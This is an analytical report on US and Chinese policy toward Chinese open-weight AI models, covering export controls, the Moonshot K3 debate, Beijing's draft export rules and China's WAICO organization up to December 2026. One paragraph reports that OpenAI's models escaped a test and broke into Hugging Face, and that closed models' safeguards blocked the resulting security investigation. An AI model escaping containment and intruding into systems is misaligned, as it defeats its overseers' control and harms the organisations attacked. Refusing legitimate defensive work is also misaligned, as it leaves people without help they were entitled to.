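Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would probably do less than Axios suggested when it wrote that the move would "effectively cut off U.S. access". The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and does not by itself forbid them to run software the company has already published. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and American companies still use its models. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and would scare off cautious customers. Treasury sanctions could go further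 by forbidding payments, which would be a serious problem for the large cloud companies that need Moonshot's agreement under K3's licence.

### What it had adopted by December

The administration's first relevant decision after K3 was a framework, completed in early August, under which companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. The framework was unlikely to affect Moonshot in any case, since the company had not submitted K3 for review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost that the administration did not want. Axios concluded that policy on Chinese open models was "far from resolved".

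By early December the American government had announced no general ban on Chinese models, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek appeared to be on the Entity List. In November, however, the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres, which rent computing power to others. The rule covers countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The department then added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in South-East Asia to the Entity List because it saw a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had happened.

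Restricting chips is more practical than restricting open models, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, while a file on Hugging Face can reach thousands of computers in a day. Chinese labs also train their best models largely on Nvidia chips that partners operate abroad, and the chip measures threaten that access. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the labs as under pressure from both the U.S. government's new rule and American AI companies trying to stop distillation.

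Some restrictions on using the models existed, but they applied to government. According to Ball, several federal departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that Congress had passed a law in 2026 that restricted some uses of DeepSeek's models only and allowed waivers. Both could be right, since Ball was describing institutions' rules for their own employees and Michael was describing a law.

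### Dean Ball and David Sacks

Michael's reply was part of a larger quarrel over Ball's post about K3. Ball guessed that the administration would eventually see that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models. Agencies could keep banks and other regulated companies away without a ban by issuing guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible back doors. He wrote that the warnings "needn't be that well justified", but that too much pressure would drive start-ups from the big cloud companies to less reputable hosts.

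David Sacks responded on 19 July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and urged the rest of Silicon Valley to oppose them. He had long argued that the largest labs favour safety rules because small competitors would struggle to comply.

Mowshowitz, who defends Ball, calls this a deliberate misreading of a prediction. He says Ball opposed a ban, and Ball wrote in the post that he might be fine with open models at K3's level of risk. But the post was easy to misread, because a phrase like "best strategy" sounds like advice and Ball's employer stood to gain if companies avoided K3. Even Mowshowitz describes the post as a subtle hint about how the government could act if it decided it had to.

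Sacks also had some evidence for his broader suspicion. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. But Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Axios that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with anyone in the administration.

Ball also argued that open models discourage investment in better ones, because few companies will pay for research that competitors give away. He said the state would then have to fund AI as a public service, an outcome he called "full AI communism" in a passage that Scientific American quotes. Others point out that companies fund free software when it helps them sell something else, as Google does with Android. Mowshowitz doubts that this would cover the cost of frontier models at current levels of spending.

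### The cases for and against restriction

The best argument for restricting Chinese models is that hidden flaws could do great damage in sensitive uses. Just Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics that the Communist Party considers sensitive. That is a relative increase, as from 20% to 30%, and most companies never mention such topics in their code. The finding also doesn't show that DeepSeek planted the flaws, which could be an unintended side effect of political training, but a defence contractor still has little reason to accept the risk.

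Just Security adds that sensitive uses are hard to separate from ordinary ones. Code written by a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. A rule that covered only military software would therefore miss some of the problem.

None of this justifies a complete ban on running the models. A ban would be hard to enforce because, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out, companies can keep downloaded weights on their own machines. An American ban also wouldn't stop criminals and foreign governments, who are most likely to misuse K3. It would mostly stop law-abiding Americans from using a model that everyone else still had.

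Restricting open Chinese models could even weaken American defences. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack code. The company instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren reports that this took hours rather than days, and that no sensitive data left the company.

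Mowshowitz thinks releasing the weights of very capable models is unsafe, yet he opposed the ban and called it "a sledgehammer". He thought making hosts liable for breaches would amount to banning cloud companies from offering the models and send customers elsewhere. He would consider keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that a model from any country be sold in the United States only after passing tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That is fairer than a ban on one country's models, and it would give Moonshot a reason to build better safeguards. But it shares the ban's main weakness, because a developer that fails the tests can still publish its weights abroad.

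### What Beijing discussed and what it proposed

China began considering limits before K3 came out. In early July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the country's best models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Quartz (2026) adds that there was no timetable and that the talks might not lead to anything.

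The Financial Times reported more detail soon after K3's launch, citing two people involved in the discussions. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry was consulting the same three companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data. Foreign customers would still be able to use the models as an online service. In practice, the download limit would have ended open releases of the models it covered, because anyone in China who could download the weights could also send them abroad.

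Xi spoke in favour of open source while these talks were going on, and the heads of Chinese labs told visitors in Shanghai that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. Graylin and colleagues suspected that the consensus behind open weights was less durable than the labs believed.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that was milder than the July reports had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The banned technologies would include AI that generates and alters malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), large models trained on the most sensitive national data. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted and require an export licence.

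China's Ministry of Commerce explained in a question-and-answer statement how the rules would apply to different ways of supplying a model that contains restricted technology.

| How a Chinese company supplies the model abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No export licence needed |
| By releasing it as open source | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
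| By installing it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

Technology that is already public would be exempt, which is sensible because controlling it would achieve nothing. The ministry said that with an automatic licence, a company could export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. On these terms, companies could still release open models, but they would have to tell the government first.

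It is unclear whether the ban covers a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Every capable coding model can write some malicious code, so a broad reading could let officials block the release of anything like Mythos, while they would allow it if they read the ban as covering only tools built for attacks. The ministry said that most of the listed technologies had specific technical thresholds, but its statement gives none for malicious code.

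The statement also helps explain what Xi meant in July. The ministry repeated his phrase about "inherent" and secondary risks and his demand for human control, but its example was misuse by people, with non-state groups or other malicious actors obtaining AI that can attack infrastructure and government systems. This supports those who doubted that Xi was talking about AI systems with goals of their own.

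Part of the scheme took effect immediately, on 16 October, requiring companies to register before exporting any listed technology. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately confirmed this. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval mattered mainly for transferring the technology itself.

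Chinese companies continued to release open models. The weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Public consultation closed on 15 November, the date given in advance by AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December.

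### Three ways China might handle its own Mythos

Shortly after K3's launch, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three scenarios for what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as dangerous as Mythos.

In "Let It Rip", a scenario by Zakaria, the lab releases the model much as Moonshot released K3, perhaps delaying the weights briefly. Zakaria saw no government system for noticing that a model was different, so officials would learn of the danger only after everyone had a copy.

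The second scenario is based on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected institutions use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Ministries would get the Chinese model first, then trusted companies, and finally the public, in a version with reduced hacking abilities. That version could still be released openly. Lily Ottinger, who wrote the scenario, thought it fairly likely but expected two problems. Almost every large Chinese technology company has its own models, so a lab would be giving its best work to competitors, and no official would want to be responsible for declaring the model safe to release.

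In the third scenario, the "black box", the state takes the model for its own use and lets the lab publish only a much weaker version. Irene Zhang, who wrote the scenario, argued that Beijing could accept this because China has so many labs that others would keep competing abroad. Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave it a 15% chance. Schneider also put the scenarios to several AI models, and Kimi gave the black box 45%, though that is weak evidence of what Beijing will do.

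The October draft moves China slightly from the first scenario towards the second by giving the government a chance to stop a model before release. But companies must themselves decide whether their technology is on the list. Ottinger had heard from Chinese researchers that labs would make their models exactly as safe as the law required, and she thought it would be bad to rely on the labs to report cyber risks. Zhang was less worried because she believed regulators kept in close touch with the labs regardless of the formal rules.

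Ottinger also thought China would be more willing to release a dangerous model if American companies had already made something similar widely available without disaster.

### The commercial pressure to close

Chinese labs may stop releasing weights even if no government tells them to. Schneider said a company can't make much money from something it gives away. Moonshot has tried to address this with a licence that requires large hosts to share their revenue. It told investors in July that it planned to go public within six months, and shareholders would probably want more income from K3's successors.

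Alibaba has already felt this pressure. The Financial Times article *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that senior managers became impatient with the resources Lin Junyang's team was spending on open models, particularly after other Chinese labs overtook Qwen in coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Alibaba then kept some models closed, but Mowshowitz thinks the experiment failed because those models weren't good enough to compete with closed American ones.

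A lab that is behind gives its models away because few people would pay for them. It has more reason to charge as it catches up, so Chinese companies would have the least commercial reason to keep their models open if those models reached the frontier. The draft export rules add a slight incentive to keep models closed, since a company that sells access through an API needs no export licence.

### What restrictions would do to China's diplomacy

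An American ban would do little harm to China's diplomacy based on open models. Kazakhstan could still download K3, and Chinese officials could present the ban as more proof, after the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Washington takes technology away from people. The chip rules are a greater threat because China's offer depends on a steady supply of good new models, which will be harder for labs to build if they lose their rented chips.

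Chinese limits on releasing weights would directly weaken China's offer to other governments. A government that had adopted K3 could keep it, but would need Beijing's permission to get the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms: China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and profits from the resulting dependence. If China stopped giving away weights but kept selling the rest, its customers would be renting AI from a foreign company that could cut them off, which is what they disliked about the American offer.

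The October draft is much less drastic, but it gives Beijing leverage that open weights do not. The Ministry of Commerce promised WAICO members easier terms for technology exports that support training, sharing and joint rule-making. A government that wants a Chinese company to install a restricted model on the government's own servers therefore has a reason to join. Beijing could also be slower to approve exports to countries that displease it.

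That would be awkward for Xi, who in July asked other countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far. The ministry defended its controls much as American officials could defend their chip controls. It cited national security, said the controls were not aimed at any country, and pointed out that other major economies have export controls too.

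## What China's rule-setting effort had achieved by December 2026

When China promised WAICO's members easier export terms in October, the organization existed mainly on paper. The only known meeting of its signatories was on 17 July, the day after the signing ceremony. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry and its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, asked the other governments how to build and run WAICO. Chinese officials also suggested ways for members to work together, but Yicai mentions no decisions.

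Two days later the state broadcaster CCTV set out WAICO's priorities in a report that Yicai republished. The main one is to build capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO is also meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to help the UN build a fair system of governance. CCTV added that members would stay free to cooperate with anyone else and would face no "unnecessary" limits on developing AI. That promise is awkward for an organization meant to harmonize standards, because a standard is useful only if it limits what people do.

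The same report promised "down-to-earth" results that people could benefit from directly. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, repeated the promise in almost the same words, according to Yicai. Wang said China was still working to get WAICO running and did not name any results achieved so far.

### Thirty-eight signatures and two known approvals

China's legislature ratified WAICO's founding agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes that China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it. WAICO was still in preparation three days later, when, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the ratification showed China's commitment to the "preparatory process".

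Russia followed on 18 November. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). No third approval is publicly known.

It is also unclear how many approvals the agreement needs before it takes effect. The Chinese legislature's decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) published in full, is a single sentence that does not specify the number. There is no sign that the agreement had taken effect by early December. China, WAICO's host, took almost four months just to ratify it. By comparison, the convention creating the International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese-led body in Hong Kong, took effect about three months after 33 countries signed it in May 2025.

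Russia's government accepted the WAICO treaty by decree, without ratification by parliament. Under Russian law, parliament has to ratify a treaty that makes an international organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. This suggests that the government's lawyers did not think WAICO's decisions would bind Russia.

Recruitment was quick at first. Eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University. They brought the total to 37. By 3 November one more country had joined, which neither Wang nor Guo named. Beijing wanted a much larger organization, so one new member in three months was slow.

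The range of members is more impressive than the recent pace. Vietnam and Brunei both signed, although their claims in the South China Sea conflict with China's. Kendra Schaefer, who doubted WAICO would succeed, had wanted to see a broader range of countries join, and these two are better evidence of breadth than Iran or Sudan. But the agreement demands little of its members, so it is easy to sign despite a dispute with China.

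WAICO has issued no known rule, standard or recommendation, and no information is available on who will lead it, what its budget is or when its members will next meet. Graylin and colleagues suggested watching, in the 90 days after their report, for a first substantive work programme and for a request for observer status from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Neither appears to have happened. Four months is a short time for a treaty organization, so this is poor evidence that WAICO will fail.

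### The pledges

Xi's three promises to developing countries run for five years, so it is too early to expect much from them. At an even pace, China would have trained nearly 400 people and connected two countries to MAZU, its weather-warning system, by 5 December.

Even so, progress is hard to check. No figures are available for how many training places China has filled, and there is no sign that it has opened any of the cooperation centres with the six regional groups. China launched MAZU a year before Xi's speech, so a fair count of new users would leave out countries already using it by then, but China has not published a list that would make this possible. Wang and Guo both spoke about WAICO in November, but neither report of their remarks mentions progress on the pledges.

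### Governments that use Chinese models

By early December, no government was publicly known to have adopted Kimi K3 for its own services, though some may have been using it without disclosing it.

Malaysia is the best example of a government that uses another Chinese open model and has joined WAICO. Yao et al. report that Malaysia's national platform for AI models and a national training laboratory use open models from Zhipu, which Malaysian engineers have adapted to keep data under the country's control. Chatham House lists Malaysia among WAICO's founders.

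This pattern would fit the idea that good models won support for China, but it has other explanations. Malaysia trades heavily with China and hosts large data centres for American companies, so it seems to do business with both sides rather than to have been won over by China. Malaysia is also not known to have backed a Chinese AI proposal that it once opposed.

Brazil's reasons for joining seem to have little to do with any Chinese model. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has often criticized big technology companies for monopolizing AI, and Yao et al. put Brazil's own investment plan at about $4 billion over four years. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to the signing. The choice of minister suggests that Brazil is more interested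 in using AI in government offices than in regulating the companies that build it.

### The September meeting between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi planned to meet on 24 September, and the Asia Society's editors thought AI governance might come up. It is unclear what, if anything, the meeting produced on AI, so there is no basis for saying that Chinese wording shaped an agreement.

Such a text can be narrow. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not set up inspections or limit what either country's labs could build.

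The most frequent request from Alvin Graylin's contacts in China for the talks with Washington was that the United States remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They described this as an easy way to show good faith. They also wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The Commerce Department's new chip controls and Entity List additions in November do not look like a concession on either request.

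Graylin thought the two governments could most easily cooperate against people who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. He expected proposals about AI escaping human control to fail. His contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and he found that neither side had a negotiator the other trusted.

### WAICO beside the UN, Paris and Brussels

Countries had several other places to discuss or make rules for AI in 2026.

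| | Who takes part | Does it bind the leading AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China but not the United States | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all 193 member states in the dialogue | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed it |
| EU AI Act | The EU's 27 members | Yes, when they sell in the EU |

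Of these, the UN competes most directly with WAICO. Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI overlaps with WAICO's plans, and Graylin and colleagues report that more than 20 countries had offered centres for a UN training network. A government that wants help with AI could ask the UN instead of WAICO, without having to justify the choice to the US government.

WAICO is also in tension with a declaration on AI that some of its members had signed as part of BRICS. In it, the BRICS leaders rejected "fragmentation and duplication" in global governance and said the UN should be at its centre, according to Yao et al. A year later, BRICS members China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa helped to found WAICO as a separate organization. China says WAICO will support the UN. That would be more convincing if WAICO paid into the UN fund or used the UN's training centres.

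China supported the UN's AI bodies but did not come up with the idea. UN members decided to create the panel in September 2024, according to General Assembly Resolution 79/325 (2025), which set the terms for the panel and the dialogue. China endorsed the idea in its action plan ten months later.

China's priorities have gained more support at the UN than its institutions have. The July dialogue received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments put capacity-building first, while most submissions from outside government put safety first. China had also put capacity-building first in the resolution it drafted for the General Assembly in 2024. This is some evidence that China can influence what countries discuss, though it may just have noticed early what poorer governments wanted.

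On 23 November Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Xi had asked for a similar framework in July, but there is no evidence that Guterres took the idea from China. Guterres had supported the idea of an international AI agency in June 2023, four months before Xi announced his first initiative on the subject.

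Independent oversight would also require more of China than anything in Xi's speech. Outsiders might want to examine a Chinese model before its release, which Beijing has not offered to allow. The call is not binding, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the members to meet the deadline.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had support from far fewer countries than WAICO, but its signatories included companies that build the most capable models. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November. Neither China nor the United States signed. The ten companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set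 no deadlines or common limits on risk.

China had asked for risk assessments and a testing system in its 2025 action plan, so it could have accepted much of this. Its absence is probably weak evidence that it objected to the content, and there is no evidence that it helped write the text. For anyone who wants rules that change how frontier models are built, though, the signatures of two leading labs matter more than those of several dozen governments without a leading lab. No comparable company has promised to follow anything that WAICO decides.

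### The World Internet Conference as a precedent

China has tried before to turn a yearly technology conference into an institution that shapes global rules. Its internet regulator held the first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, in November 2014. Late on the last night, the organizers slipped a draft declaration under guests' hotel-room doors and asked for comments by the next morning. The draft called on countries to respect "internet sovereignty", meaning each government's right to control the internet within its borders. Some guests objected, and the organizers closed the conference without adopting the declaration.

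Xi came in person the following year and centred his speech on the same principle. The audience included Pakistan's president and the prime ministers of Russia and Kazakhstan. All three countries later helped to found WAICO. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Google's, Sundar Pichai, attended the event in 2017.

In 2022 China turned the conference into a permanent international organization based in Beijing. Its roughly 100 initial members were companies, institutions and individuals from about 20 countries, rather than states. The organization still holds its annual summit, publishes reports and gives awards. No government or company has to follow its recommendations, and ICANN, a non-profit in California, still coordinates the internet's system of addresses. Yao et al. report that the UN's forum on internet governance became permanent in December 2025 after two decades of provisional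 status.

The World Internet Conference has been well attended, has lasted more than a decade and has given Chinese officials a regular audience for their ideas, but it has achieved very little in making rules. WAICO starts from a stronger position because its members are states and it has a treaty, which could give it a staff and a budget that outlast any one conference.

China got further with internet rules when it worked through the UN. Russia, with China's support, proposed a global cybercrime treaty there, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 after Western governments negotiated changes. It will bind the countries that ratify it. WAICO's members could push for an AI treaty in the same way, but they would have only 38 of the 97 votes needed for a simple majority if every UN member voted.
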